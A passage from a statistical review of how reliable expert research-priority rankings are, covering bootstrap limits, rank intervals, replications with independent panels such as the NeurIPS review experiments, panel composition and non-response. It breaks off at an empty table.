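An organiser can publish a range for each idea's rank by resampling the panel many times, ranking the ideas each time and reporting the places into which each idea falls in 95% of the resamples. Hall and Miller (2009) showed in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* that this method makes ranks look more certain than they are when items are nearly tied.

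Suppose ideas A and B have equal support in the pool. In any one panel, chance will usually put one of them ahead, say A. Every resample comes from that panel, so the results scatter around A's accidental lead instead of around zero. Over many such exercises, the leader would stay ahead in at least 75% of the resamples about half the time. In about one exercise in ten, it would stay ahead in at least 95%, and the organiser would seem to have strong evidence of a difference that doesn't exist.

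When more than two ideas are tied, the errors affect the whole range of ranks. Hall and Miller give the example of five tied items. A fresh sample could put any of them in any place from first to fifth, so each has an average rank of 3 and a variance of 2. If one item's average happens to be one standard error too high, the resamples give it an average rank of 1.95, which is too good, and a variance of 1.4, which makes the rank look too precise.

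One remedy is to draw resamples smaller than the original sample. This adds noise, so accidental leads in the original data matter less. Hall and Miller tried it on a ranking of 75 secondary schools in New South Wales, based on the share of final exams in which pupils earned a credit. The ordinary bootstrap gave 95% intervals that averaged more than 14 places. When they drew only 35.5% as many exams for each school, the intervals became 58% longer on average, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks.

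The analyst still has to choose the size of the smaller resamples. Hall and Miller's method for choosing it works best when items are either practically tied or clearly apart. When the gaps between items are about as large as the chance errors, as they are for many ideas near a top-20 cut-off, even the smaller resamples can give the wrong answer.

The problem affects the main results of Yoshida and colleagues much less, because they resampled to study agreement over a whole list. Correcting their results for the noise in the full panel only moved r from 0.17 to 0.16. The problem matters more to anyone who treats how often a particular idea reached the top 20 as the probability that it belongs there.

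### Giving each rank an interval

Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, avoid the problem by comparing items in pairs. To apply their method to idea A, an analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Calculate the difference between A's average score and that of every other idea, with a margin of error for each difference.
2. Widen the margins until there is a 95% chance that all of A's true differences lie within them at once.
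3. Count the ideas that are clearly ahead of A and those that are clearly behind it, ignoring any whose margin includes zero.
4. Give A a best possible rank of one plus the number clearly ahead, and a worst possible rank of the total number of ideas minus the number clearly behind.

They illustrate this with five American commuting zones, ranked by a measure of children's chances of moving up the income ladder. Trenton came third with an estimate of 0.433. Linton (0.608) was clearly ahead of it and Albany (0.331) was clearly behind. Gordon (0.443) and Jordan (0.413, with a large margin of error) were too close to Trenton to tell which ranked higher, so Trenton could be second, third or fourth.

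Analysts can also use the pairwise comparisons to find every item that might belong in the top group. In the example, four of the five zones could have been among the best two. A research funder could similarly ask for a set of ideas with a 95% chance of containing the pool's entire true top 20. The set would usually contain more than 20 ideas, and the funder could judge from its size how much the panel had left undecided.

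Working with differences is particularly useful for CHNRI data because, when the same people score two ideas, their leniency affects both scores equally and drops out of the difference. The usual confidence interval around a single score still includes it, which is one reason why overlapping intervals don't prove a tie. The *csranks* software for the statistical language R (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) carries out the whole procedure, using only the average scores and a table of how their errors vary together.

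The resulting intervals are sometimes narrow. When Mogstad and colleagues applied the method to the 2018 PISA tests, which compare pupils' attainment across countries, only a few developed countries could have been among the top or bottom three. Rankings of the 50 most populous commuting zones were also fairly reliable. But in the full national list, the data were seldom enough to tell whether a given place had relatively high or low mobility.

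In an experiment in Seattle and the surrounding county, researchers helped low-income families move to areas whose estimated mobility was in the top third for the county. Mogstad and colleagues found that these areas did not have statistically higher mobility than the rest. Some families may have moved to places that ranked highly by luck, and a funder who treats a top-20 list of research priorities as exact takes the same risk with grants.

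The general method relies on large-sample approximations, so its intervals may be unreliable for a panel of 15. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, 2024) gives intervals that are valid at any sample size, but only for polls in which each person picks one option. To compare two parties, the analyst looks only at the respondents who chose one of them. If the parties were equally popular, each of these votes would be equally likely to go to either, and a particular party would get at least eight out of ten votes about 5.5% of the time. The analyst then adjusts for the number of comparisons. The method produced informative intervals from the 2019 Australian Election Survey, even in territories with few respondents. An organiser could use it by asking each scorer to name a single best idea, but would lose what the scorers thought of the other ideas.

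### People and ideas outside the data

All these intervals describe chance variation among people like those who took part. The organisers of the newborn exercise invited 200 of the most productive researchers, by publications over five years, and 400 programme experts from an existing network. They had no category for parents or for researchers who had published little. Resampling the 91 completed questionnaires cannot show what people in those groups would have said.

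Only 91 of the 600 people invited completed the scoring. Suppose the other 509 would have given the 10th-placed idea an average of 65 instead of 79, while agreeing with the 91 about everything else. The average over all 600 would have been about 67, which would have put the idea well outside the top 50. The published interval for this idea, 71 to 82, would have missed that average, and the organisers could not have detected the error from the 91 responses. If the 509 had scored every idea lower by the same amount, the ranking wouldn't have changed. The ranking is at risk when people decline for reasons connected to particular ideas, for example because the list neglects their own specialty.

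Yoshida and colleagues suggest comparing scorers who replied at once with those who replied only after reminders. A difference between the two groups would be a useful warning sign if late repliers resemble people who never reply, but they may not. Organisers would also need to record when each person replied.

Missing ideas are even harder to detect. The organisers asked each invited person for three suggestions, and 132 people sent in 396. An expert group then removed or merged apparent duplicates, which left 205. A resampled panel can only reorder those 205, so a strong proposal that nobody submitted cannot reach the top in any of the 1,000 simulations. In their report on the exercise, Yoshida and colleagues accept that the highest-scoring questions may favour topics that researchers already know well, including work already in progress.

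Resampling takes little effort, because the organisers already have the data and a computer can do the work in minutes, whereas a second exercise would mean recruiting a new panel. It also gives an approximate upper limit on stability. A second panel would differ from the first by chance, as resampled panels do, and probably in recruitment and response too, so it would usually agree less with the original than the resampled panels agree with one another.

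An organiser can estimate this limit by comparing two simulated panels that have no members in common. The simplest way is to split the real panel at random into halves, correlate their average scores, and repeat this many times. If h is the typical correlation between halves, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an expected correlation of 2h / (1 + h) between two panels of the original size. Halves of the newborn panel should correlate at about 0.90, which implies just under 0.95 for two panels of 91. If the halves in another exercise correlated at only 0.5, the formula would give about 0.67 for two full panels. Its organisers would have good reason to publish broad groups of ideas instead of a numbered list, whatever they later learned about the people who hadn't replied.

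## What happens when independent panels rank the same field

Resampling cannot introduce anybody new, so the only way to find out how a second panel would rank a field is to recruit one. The cleanest test is to split one group of experts at random and keep the halves apart. Any disagreement between the halves is then due to chance, because they come from the same pool and follow the same procedure. Comparing panels that were deliberately made different instead tests whether that difference affects the ranking.

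### Two panels of twelve

Gillis, Tomkinson and colleagues (2013) ran a test of this kind in *Research priorities for child and adolescent physical activity and sedentary behaviours*. They invited 46 senior researchers from around the world and randomly split the 24 who accepted into two panels of 12. Both panels completed a three-round online Delphi survey, and neither knew about the other until the last round.

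In the first round, each expert named the five most important research issues for the next ten years. Three investigators merged the duplicates, which left 26 issues from Panel A and 34 from Panel B. In the second round, members rated their own panel's issues from 1 to 5, and the investigators kept the 20 from each panel with the highest average ratings. In the third round, all 24 experts ranked their own panel's 20 issues and then the other panel's 20.

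Experts on the same panel hardly agreed with each other. The average rank correlation between two members was 0.20 in Panel A and 0.13 in Panel B. The ranks members gave to each issue had an average standard deviation of 5.1 places in Panel A and 5.3 in Panel B, compared with about 5.8 for random rankings of 20 issues.

The two panels agreed with each other much more than their individual members did. Their rankings correlated at 0.79 on Panel A's list (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.96) and 0.52 on Panel B's (0.21 to 0.83). Both intervals are wide.

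The Spearman–Brown formula predicts roughly this level of agreement. With 12 members, a single-scorer reliability of 0.20 gives a panel reliability of 0.75, and 0.13 gives 0.64. The expected correlation between two panels is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which here is about 0.69. That figure lies between the two observed correlations and inside both intervals. Gillis and colleagues took the agreement between panels as a reason for confidence in the results, but they did not make this calculation.

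The test is too small to support much more than that. The two correlations come from the same 24 people ranking partly the same issues, so they aren't independent confirmations, and predictions of 0.65 or 0.80 would also have fit within the intervals. Still, the result suggests that experts who agree as little as these did can produce a meaningful list. If the formula holds, two panels from this pool would need about 45 members each, rather than 12, to correlate at 0.90. The newborn data gave almost the same number, though the two lists were so different that this may be a coincidence.

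The lower correlation on Panel B's list may also be due to chance. Another possible reason is that the issues on Panel B's shortlist had closer average ratings, from 4.0 to 4.8, compared with 3.5 to 5.0 on Panel A's.

### Disagreeing about the list and disagreeing about the order

The two shortlists of 20 issues had only 11 in common. The correlations don't measure this kind of disagreement, because a panel can't rank an issue that nobody on it proposed.

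Some of the mismatches between the two shortlists must have arisen at the proposal stage. Panel A discarded only six of its 26 issues before the final round, so at least three of Panel B's nine unmatched issues never came up in Panel A, or came up in words that the investigators didn't recognise as the same issue. Panel B discarded 14, so its members might have proposed all nine of Panel A's unmatched issues and then rated them too low.

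A panel could leave an issue off its shortlist and still think it important. The investigators combined the two lists into 29 issues and ordered them by the sum of everyone's ranks. Five of the top six had been on both shortlists. The exception, in fourth place, was how health depends on the amount of activity and sitting. By the rank sums, Panel A placed it joint seventh out of 29 and Panel B joint second, so whichever panel had left it out ranked it highly when shown it.

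Although the two panels of 12 left out many of each other's issues, they agreed fairly well about what belonged at the top of the combined list. Eight of the ten issues with the best rank sums in Panel A were also among Panel B's ten best, when chance would give between three and four. This comparison is rough because the sums mix positions from two separate lists of 20. The results give an organiser with few experts a reason to collect ideas widely, even from people who won't have time to score them.

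The figure of 11 also depends on how the investigators matched the issues. One entry on the combined list calls for long-term studies of how activity and sitting affect health, and another is about how sitting affects health independent of other behaviours. With looser matching, these could have counted as one issue, and stricter matching could have split an issue that the investigators merged. The correlations are less sensitive to this because both panels saw the same wording when they ranked each list.

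### Three panels judging the same operations

Medical researchers had earlier used parallel panels to judge when an operation is justified. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*. In this method, experts rate detailed clinical scenarios from 1 to 9 by the balance of risk and benefit. The researchers set up three panels of nine for coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and three more for hysterectomy. They drew the members at random, within strata, from lists of experts nominated by specialist societies.

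The three heart panels agreed with one another on 94% to 96% of scenarios about whether the operation was inappropriate. For hysterectomy, the three pairs of panels agreed on 88%, 70% and 74%. The heart panels look much more consistent, but by a measure called kappa they were not. Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen anyway:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

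Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For inappropriate use, it was 0.52 for the heart panels and 0.51 for the hysterectomy panels. Kappa and raw agreement together imply that chance alone would have given the heart panels about 90% agreement, presumably because panelists judged very few scenarios inappropriate. On whether heart surgery was necessary, raw agreement was slightly lower, at 92% to 93%, but kappa was 0.83.

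Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's ratings to the records of real patients. The proportion of operations that counted as necessary varied by 20% from panel to panel, but the proportion that counted as inappropriate varied by 100%. An auditor could apparently have found twice as much unjustified surgery by using another panel's criteria. The disagreements were few, but they changed the inappropriate proportion a lot because so few operations were in that category. Top-20 lists drawn from hundreds of ideas have the same weakness. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the ratings should not by themselves decide an individual patient's care.

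### Two committees judging the same papers

The largest replications come from machine learning. At the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence had two committees review the same 166 papers. They split the reviewers between the committees at random and divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, by hand. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the papers, or 26%. One accepted 44 papers and the other 43, but they had only 22 in common.

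Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference, which had more than five times as many submissions. They secretly duplicated 10% of the papers and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first scores came out, 203 (23%) had a split decision. The 882 include 118 papers that their authors withdrew, and without those the share is 26.6%.

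The table shows how many of each committee's selections the other committee also chose. The first row uses the rank sums from the children's activity study.

| Selection | Chosen by each panel | Chosen by both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's activity, top 10 of 29 issues | 10 and 10 | 8 | 3.4 |
| NeurIPS 2014, accepted papers | 44 and 43 | 22 | 11.4 |
| NeurIPS 2021, accepted papers | 206 and 195 | 99 | 45.5 |
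| NeurIPS 2021, papers picked for a talk or spotlight | 29 and 25 | 3 | 0.8 |

In both years, a new committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers and nearly nine in ten of those picked for special attention. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that choosing papers for special attention may be more subjective, since organisers also consider how many people would be interested. But they also found that the conference's choices came closer to chance as they raised the bar for acceptance.

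Area chairs were shown the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees disagreed. In 48% of their answers, they said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In another 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they said the other committee had been right. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so agreement within a small panel does not guarantee that another panel would agree.

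One flaw in the 2021 experiment matters little. Some authors put less effort into defending the copy with worse reviews, and for 50 papers they commented only on the copy with the higher score. But the conference accepted only two of those 50, so those papers can account for few of the split decisions.

### Why the committees agreed less than the formula predicts

The average scores of the two 2014 committees correlated at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence call this consistent with the 0.50 they expect from their model of reviewer scores, but the model gives 0.50 for two single reviewers, and each committee averaged at least three reviewers' scores. For averages of three, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.75, about three standard errors above the observed value. If 0.55 is right for committees of three, the reliability of a single reviewer must have been about 0.29.

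The most likely cause is the assumption that reviewers' errors are independent. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, makes this point about ICLR, another machine learning conference, whose public scores are final ones. By then, reviewers have read each other's comments and the authors' reply, and some have moved their scores closer together. A model based on only one committee per paper treats this convergence as shared recognition of the paper's quality, and therefore overestimates how well a second committee would agree.

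The 2021 results fit this explanation. The committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before author responses and reviewer discussion, and at 0.586 afterwards. So the discussion barely increased agreement between the committees, even if it increased agreement within each one. The 0.575 correlation implies a single-reviewer reliability of 0.25 if a committee typically had four reviews of each paper by then, or 0.31 if it had three. Both are well below the 0.50 from the 2014 model, though the two conferences were seven years apart.

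Huang also tested whether one committee's scores can be used to estimate a second committee's decisions, using a model based on nearly 135,000 ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025. With four reviewers per paper, the usual number at NeurIPS in 2021, the model predicted that two committees would disagree on 21.9% of decided papers. The NeurIPS experiment found 26.6%. Adding some randomness to the final decision raised the prediction to 25.7%. An underestimate is what one would expect if reviewers influence each other, but its size is uncertain because Huang wrote the analysis plan after fitting the model and used reviews from a different conference.

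This matters for research priorities mainly when panel members talk to each other. CHNRI scorers work alone, so their agreement can't come from discussion, although it can still come from shared training or a shared employer. A workshop that ends in consensus is harder to assess, because its members' final votes are weak evidence of what a second workshop would have decided. The children's activity panels, whose members answered anonymously and never met, produced results close to what the formula predicts, but 24 people were too few to reveal a modest shortfall.

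### Papers and treatments are not research questions

Reviewers can check a finished paper's proofs or look up earlier work, and an operation has a record of outcomes. Scorers of a research question must guess what a study would find and who would use the answer, so they may well agree less than reviewers of papers do. The single-scorer figures suggest this, at about 0.16 for newborn health and for children's activity compared with roughly 0.25 to 0.31 for NeurIPS, but these figures also depend on how varied the items were.

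Priority panels have more scorers than NeurIPS, which relies on only three or four people per paper. Everyone on a CHNRI panel also scores the same list, so harsh scorers affect the ranking much less than harsh reviewers affect NeurIPS decisions. The NeurIPS finding that half of accepted papers would change with a different panel is therefore a poor guide to how much a large CHNRI ranking would change. It may be a fair guide when each idea has only three or four ratings.

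Reviewers' judgements of papers can also be checked roughly against later citations. Seven years on, Cortes and Lawrence found no relation between reviewers' scores and citations among 414 accepted papers (the correlation was 0.05). Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting the best ones.

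### Lists made years apart

Organisers often return to a subject after several years, but the new list is rarely a good test of the old one. For example, two exercises on newborn health, one global with 91 scorers and one on humanitarian emergencies with 28, concerned the same age group. But babies in refugee camps have different needs, and each panel scored its own list of ideas, so differences between the results could be entirely appropriate.

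In 2008, a workshop of scientists and practitioners chose 100 priority questions for protecting the world's biodiversity. In *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues had 222 people score the same questions for relevance. Each person was given a random ten, so every question got about 22 ratings. The researchers compared the new scores with the number of review articles on each question, not with an earlier ranking, so the exercise can't show whether priorities had changed.

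A change in priorities would be hard to interpret. Questions about new technology, such as genetically modified organisms and nanotechnology, scored clearly lower than the rest. Jucker and colleagues doubt that the field had lost interest in them since 2008, because conservationists had taken up drones and genetic tools in the meantime. They point out that respondents gave higher scores to topics they knew, and that they knew these topics least. A panel with more technologists might have scored them higher in either year.

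When lists contain different questions, comparing them means deciding which questions match. Kark, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) avoided this in *Priority Questions and Horizon Scanning for Conservation* by sorting the questions from eight lists, drawn from several countries, into broad categories. They report that the share of questions in each category was strongly correlated from list to list. Even so, climate change accounted for 4% of the questions on the Israeli list and 30% on one of the American lists. The lists were also not independent, since Sutherland, a co-author of the comparison, was the first author of three of them.

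The two British lists illustrate the difficulty. Questions on climate change rose from 11 of 100 in 2006 to 14 of 69 in 2010, and questions on politics and policy rose from 6 to 15. In those four years the world changed, and the remit shifted from ecological questions relevant to policy to conservation policy itself. The new remit could easily account for the increase in policy questions. The increase in climate questions is small enough to be chance. If each list were a random draw from a larger stock of good questions, the difference would be only about 1.6 standard errors.

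Broad categories can also hide disagreement. *Priorities for tuberculosis research* (Rylance, Pai and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 33 research agendas published between 1998 and 2010. Drugs came up in 28 of them and diagnosis in 27, but the most common specific topic, new tests for active tuberculosis, came up in only 14, and the development of new drugs in seven. This is partly because many agendas covered only children, HIV or drug resistance, so leaving out a topic did not necessarily mean rejecting it. The agreement on drugs and diagnosis is also weaker evidence than agreement among 33 separate groups would be, because 40 of the 223 authors had worked on more than one agenda.

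Terry, Charles and colleagues (2018) met the same obstacle on a larger scale in *An analysis of research priority-setting at the World Health Organization*. They extracted 2,145 priorities from 116 documents, and could compare them across diseases only after assigning each one to a stage of research, such as finding causes, developing solutions or putting solutions into practice. Putting solutions into practice accounted for 43% of the priorities. Classifying priorities by stage helps show where an organisation's interests lie, but two questions at the same stage may have nothing else in common, and a funder would not regard a trial of one as a substitute for a trial of the other.

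Even with perfect matching, the overlap between an old list and a new one should be compared with the overlap expected between two panels scoring at the same time. Two panels of 55 from the newborn pool would probably share about 13 of their top 20 if they scored the same ideas in the same week. If a repeat ten years later shared 11, chance would explain about seven of the nine missing ideas, and the other two could also be due to chance. To detect real change, the organisers would have to give the new panel the old questions in their original wording, and split that panel at random to measure how much its halves disagreed.

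## The view that who is on the panel matters more than how many

Two randomly chosen halves of a panel contain much the same mix of people, so comparing their rankings can't reveal a bias that the whole panel shares. Organisers who care most about membership worry about this bias because adding scorers of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

A group's slant on an idea is the difference between its average rating and the whole pool's average. For a panel recruited from that group, the expected squared error is the slant squared, plus the variance of individual ratings divided by the number of scorers. Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows.

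Suppose individual ratings of an idea have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the average rating in the group supplying the panel differs from the whole pool's average by 6 points. With 25 scorers from that group, the chance error is also 6 points, and the typical total error is 8.5 (the square root of 36 + 36). With 400 scorers, the total error is still 6.2. A panel of 25 picked at random from the whole pool would have a typical error of 6.0, slightly less than that of 400 people from the slanted group.

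If the slant were only 1 point, nearly all the error in a panel of 25 would come from chance, and recruiting more people of the same kind would be worthwhile. Chance and slant contribute equally to the error when a panel has 25 scorers and a slant of 6 points, 100 scorers and a slant of 3, or 900 scorers and a slant of 1. The dispute is therefore mostly about how large slants are in practice.

*Research priorities to reduce the impact of COVID-19* takes the opposite view, that the CHNRI method is "not too sensitive to the composition of the group" if scorers are motivated and have independent knowledge. It notes that each of its 52 scorers contributed less than 2% of the result. This limits the influence of any one scorer with unusual opinions, but 27 of the 52 worked in low- or middle-income countries, and any opinion those 27 shared affected more than half of the result.

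### Richer and poorer countries in the newborn exercise

Yoshida and colleagues divided the 91 newborn health scorers by role and, separately, by country income. The 61 researchers and the 30 others (policymakers, donors, programme managers and health practitioners) shared 10 of their top 20 ideas. The 53 scorers in high-income countries and the 38 in low- and middle-income countries shared only 8.

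Scorers in the poorer countries were also more generous, with a median score 15 points higher. The gap ranged from 7 points on whether researchers could answer the question to 24 on whether the results would reach the worst-off. This would not have affected the ranking if the gap on each criterion was the same for every idea, because every total would have risen by the same amount.

When two groups of experts score ideas differently, their rankings differ only if the gap between their scores varies from idea to idea. Suppose experts from richer countries give idea A 80 and idea B 70, while experts from poorer countries give them 85 and 95. The second group scores A 5 points higher and B 25 points higher, so it ranks B first.

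Chance explains part of why the overlaps were only 10 and 8, because small groups disagree even when their members are picked at random. Under the normal model with a single-scorer reliability of 0.16, two random groups of these sizes would share about 13 ideas, or perhaps 12, since the model slightly overestimates overlap. Researchers and others shared two or three fewer than that, which could easily be chance. The groups from richer and poorer countries shared four or five fewer, which is harder to attribute to chance. Chance would therefore account for seven or eight of the 12 ideas on which those two groups differed, and membership for the rest.

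The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the slant. Eight shared ideas correspond to a correlation of a little over 0.6 between the two groups' scores, which had a standard deviation of about 14 points within each group. After removing chance error and the 15-point difference in level, the groups' scores for an idea would typically differ by about ten points. Scores from a panel drawn from only one group would differ from the average of an evenly mixed pool by half that, about five points. Chance error falls to five points at about 30 scorers, so in a larger one-sided panel the slant would be the bigger source of error.

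This estimate comes from one overlap in one exercise. If the groups had shared 10 ideas, the break-even point would have been nearly 50 scorers, and with 6 it would have been about 20. All of these figures are close to the size of ordinary CHNRI panels, which suggests that membership matters at least as much as size when all the scorers come from one group.

Few panels are that one-sided, though. The newborn panel was 58% from richer countries, which by the same estimate gives a slant of less than one point compared with an even mix. Even an 80–20 split would give a slant of only about three points, and chance would cause more error than that until the panel had almost 90 members. Organisers who recruit a reasonable number of people from both groups therefore get most of the benefit of an even mix.

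Membership also mattered less for the highest-ranked ideas. The full panel's top five were in the top 20 of all four subgroups, and researchers and non-researchers had the same top three in the same order. The sixth-ranked idea varied more, coming third among scorers in richer countries but falling outside the top 20 among those in poorer countries.

### A reported correlation of zero

Tomlinson, Darmstadt and colleagues (2019) reported much deeper disagreement in *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development*, a CHNRI exercise in which 69 experts scored 54 questions. The rank correlation was −0.001 both between experts in richer and poorer countries and between academics and non-academics. Between women and men, it was 0.27. Tomlinson and colleagues find the lack of agreement between countries unsurprising, given how much early childhood programmes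 differ around the world.

These correlations are hard to reconcile with the published scores. Academics scored the 54 questions from 51.2 to 87.1, and non-academics scored them from 46.9 to 89.2. Both groups averaged about 75. The bottom question scored 52.7 overall, so neither group can have given it more than about 57 unless blanks were very unevenly spread. By the same reasoning, both groups must have scored each of the bottom three questions below 59. Both groups also ranked the overall top two questions in their own top five. For the correlation to be zero, they would have to rank many of the remaining questions in roughly opposite orders.

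Two different comparisons have the same figure, to three decimal places, which also suggests a mistake. The claim that experts in richer countries gave much lower scores probably contains another. Tomlinson and colleagues report that these experts' scores averaged 61.2 and peaked at 78.3, but elsewhere they list the experts' top question at 90.4, with 78.3 as the level of agreement on it. They seem to have reported the agreement figures instead of the scores.

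The groups may still have disagreed more than chance would explain. But until someone recalculates the correlations from the raw data, this exercise is poor evidence that geography or occupation determines a ranking.

### Agreeing on what is important

Membership seems to matter little in the Delphi data from Manyara and colleagues. In the burn-care survey, panels of 20 patients and carers reproduced 68% of the item medians, and panels of 20 clinicians reproduced 66%. With panels of 60, the figures were 80% and 81%. Men and women in another survey also gave nearly the same results. Researchers were the exception in the survey on surrogate outcomes, where panels of 80 researchers reproduced 73% of the medians, compared with 86% for panels of 80 clinicians or 80 specialists in trial methods.

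These figures describe how consistent each group's results were from one sample to the next, not whether the groups agreed. Patients and clinicians could each give the same answers in every sample and still disagree with each other about every item.

Manyara and colleagues also cite a more direct comparison, a later analysis of the burn-care data in which agreement between participants from richer and poorer countries was above 90% on all items. The original survey, *Establishment of a core outcome set for burn care research*, included a broad group of 794 participants from 77 countries, 18% of them from low-income countries.

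People can agree on which outcomes are important and still rank them differently. Suppose one group gives pain, infection and scarring average ratings of 8.8, 8.2 and 7.6 out of 9, and another gives them 7.6, 8.2 and 8.8. If 7 or above counts as critical, the groups agree completely on what every trial should measure, but their rankings are exactly reversed, a correlation of −1. The order doesn't matter for a checklist that includes all three outcomes, but it does for a funder who can afford only one study.

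High agreement is also easier to reach when most items are good. If two groups independently rated nine out of ten items critical, they would agree on 82% of items by chance. Organisers of research rankings usually remove weak ideas before scoring, so different groups will agree that most of what remains is worth doing.

### Policymakers, specialists and patients

The largest direct comparison of professions is *Policymakers' and Scientists' Ranks of Research Priorities for Resource-Management Policy* (Rudd and Fleishman, 2014), a study from American environmental management. Its 602 respondents repeatedly saw four of 40 research questions and picked the ones whose answers would improve policy the most and the least. The resulting rankings did not differ significantly between the 279 scientists and the 186 government policymakers (p = 0.11).

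Rudd and Fleishman found that individual respondents differed a lot in their preferences, and used a statistical method to sort them into eight clusters. On a scale where the average question scored 2.5, a question about toxic pollutants scored 3.2 in one cluster and 0.6 in another. Neither profession nor age, gender, education or experience predicted which cluster a person belonged to.

This is decent evidence against a simple divide between science and policy, but the test was weaker than its sample size suggests. Rudd and Fleishman dropped 33 of the 40 questions to satisfy the clustering method's assumptions, and six of the remaining seven had ranked 25th or lower. They therefore compared scientists and policymakers almost entirely on questions that neither group would have put first. Comparing the two groups' full rankings would have been more informative. Even for the seven questions,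 a p-value of 0.11 doesn't show that the groups agreed.

Rudd and Fleishman suggest that the groups may have been so similar because of how the questions were chosen. Twenty-five people, mostly from government agencies and nonprofits, had cut 531 questions to 40, aiming to keep those most useful for policy. If they succeeded, both groups should have liked the list. In other exercises too, the people who write the shortlist can remove disagreements before anyone scores it.

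Rudd and Fleishman also contrast their result with a ranking by 592 coastal scientists from 91 countries, who placed a question on ocean acidification second, whereas the American respondents placed it 20th. The two groups ranked different lists of questions, so the difference may not be an effect of expertise. Only two of the 19 questions ahead of it on the American list were specifically about coasts or fisheries, so it would have come third among the marine questions alone.

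Campbell, Hann and colleagues (1999) note in *The Effect of Panel Membership and Feedback on Ratings* that, in earlier observational studies, panels of mixed physicians reached different judgements from panels with a single specialty. Chance could produce some of this difference, because even three hysterectomy panels that Shekelle and colleagues recruited in the same way agreed only moderately about inappropriate surgery. A difference between a mixed panel and a panel of surgeons shows an effect of specialty only if it is larger than the usual difference between two mixed panels.

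Most of the evidence on patients compares the research they say they want with what researchers study. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, looked at the first 14 James Lind Alliance partnerships. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments in the priorities that patients, carers and clinicians agreed on, compared with 37% in a sample of non-commercial trials recruiting in the UK and 86% in commercial ones. A broad group including education, exercise, psychological therapy and social care made up 59% of treatments in the priorities, 32% in non-commercial trials and 3% in commercial trials, according to a table that Crowe and colleagues corrected later that year.

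The gap is large, but researchers' opinions are only one possible cause. Companies pay for trials of products they can sell, and drug trials are often easier to design than trials of social care. Crowe and colleagues also selected trials by date and country, not by disease. The partnerships covered conditions such as tinnitus and pressure ulcers, for which there may be fewer drugs to test. If researchers had scored the partnerships' questions, they might have agreed with patients more than their trials suggest.

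A review of dialysis research, *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent*, avoids the problem of mismatched diseases. It found that only about 20% of clinical research addressed the top ten priorities of patients and their carers, and that four of the ten received almost no attention. The 20% figure is hard to judge without knowing how many other worthwhile questions there were. The four neglected priorities are stronger evidence that research didn't match what patients and carers wanted studied.

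Patients can also change a list by proposing ideas researchers would not have thought of. Stephen Holgate, a leading British respiratory researcher, said that without the asthma partnership nobody would have identified breathing exercises as a subject with so much support. A funder later paid for a randomised trial of the exercises.

### People who do not reply

Inviting a balanced group isn't enough if only some of them respond. Non-response shifts an idea's average score by the share of invited people who didn't respond, multiplied by the difference between the average score responders gave the idea and the average non-responders would have given it.

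Tomlinson and colleagues invited 348 experts to score the questions, and 80% did not, leaving 69 who did. If the missing experts would have scored a question five points lower than the respondents did, the published score is four points too high. Doubling the response rate would still leave an error of three points if the difference stayed the same. In the COVID-19 exercise, 50 of 642 society members sent in scores, and the organisers added two from the management team. The same five-point difference would produce an error of about 4.6 points.

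Tomlinson and colleagues argue that about 24 scorers are enough to cancel out personal biases. That might be true of individual quirks, but not of the bias that arises when many people share a reason for not replying. They acknowledge that people who weren't fluent in English would have had trouble taking part and that most of the experts came from the health sciences. They were also surprised that the list had no questions about delivering programmes in humanitarian settings. A more varied group might have proposed some.

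Rudd and Fleishman knew even less about who was missing. They could not calculate a response rate because they asked people to forward the survey to colleagues. Another 884 people started the survey but did not finish it. They doubt that self-selection explains the agreement between scientists and policymakers, because respondents came from so many disciplines and institutions. But scientists and policymakers who volunteer for a long survey on policy-relevant research may have similar priorities wherever they work.

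Yoshida and colleagues proposed comparing early and late responders. Organisers could do this by splitting the panel at the first reminder and counting the ideas that appear in both groups' top 20. They should then compare this count with the overlap between random groups of the same sizes. If the newborn panel had consisted of 60 early and 31 late scorers, the expected overlap would again have been about 13.

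Differences on single ideas would be less useful. With groups of 60 and 31, the standard error of a difference is about six points, so about ten of the 205 ideas would differ by more than 12 points by chance. A pattern across ideas would be more worrying, such as late responders consistently preferring research on delivering existing treatments.

The organisers could then estimate how much non-responders might have changed the result. Suppose early scorers gave an idea 80 and late scorers gave it 70, for a panel average of 77. If the 509 people who didn't reply would also have given it 70, the average for all 600 invited people would be 71. Late scorers are only a rough guide to people who never reply, so the organisers would learn more by asking a random sample of non-responders to score ten ideas, which might take only a few minutes.

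### Averaging the groups or reporting both

Yoshida and colleagues recommend including a wide range of experts so that no subgroup has undue influence. But the pooled ranking still depends on how many members of each group reply. In the earlier example, scorers from richer countries preferred idea A by ten points and those from poorer countries preferred idea B by ten. With 53 scorers from richer countries and 38 from poorer ones, A wins by 1.6 points. If the numbers were reversed, B would win by the same margin, even with each group's preferences unchanged.

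The newborn lists show how much each group's choices counted in the pooled top 20. The last column gives the normal model's estimate of the overlap for a random group of the same size.

| Group | Scorers | Group's top 20 also in the pooled top 20 | Expected for a random group |
|---|---|---|---|
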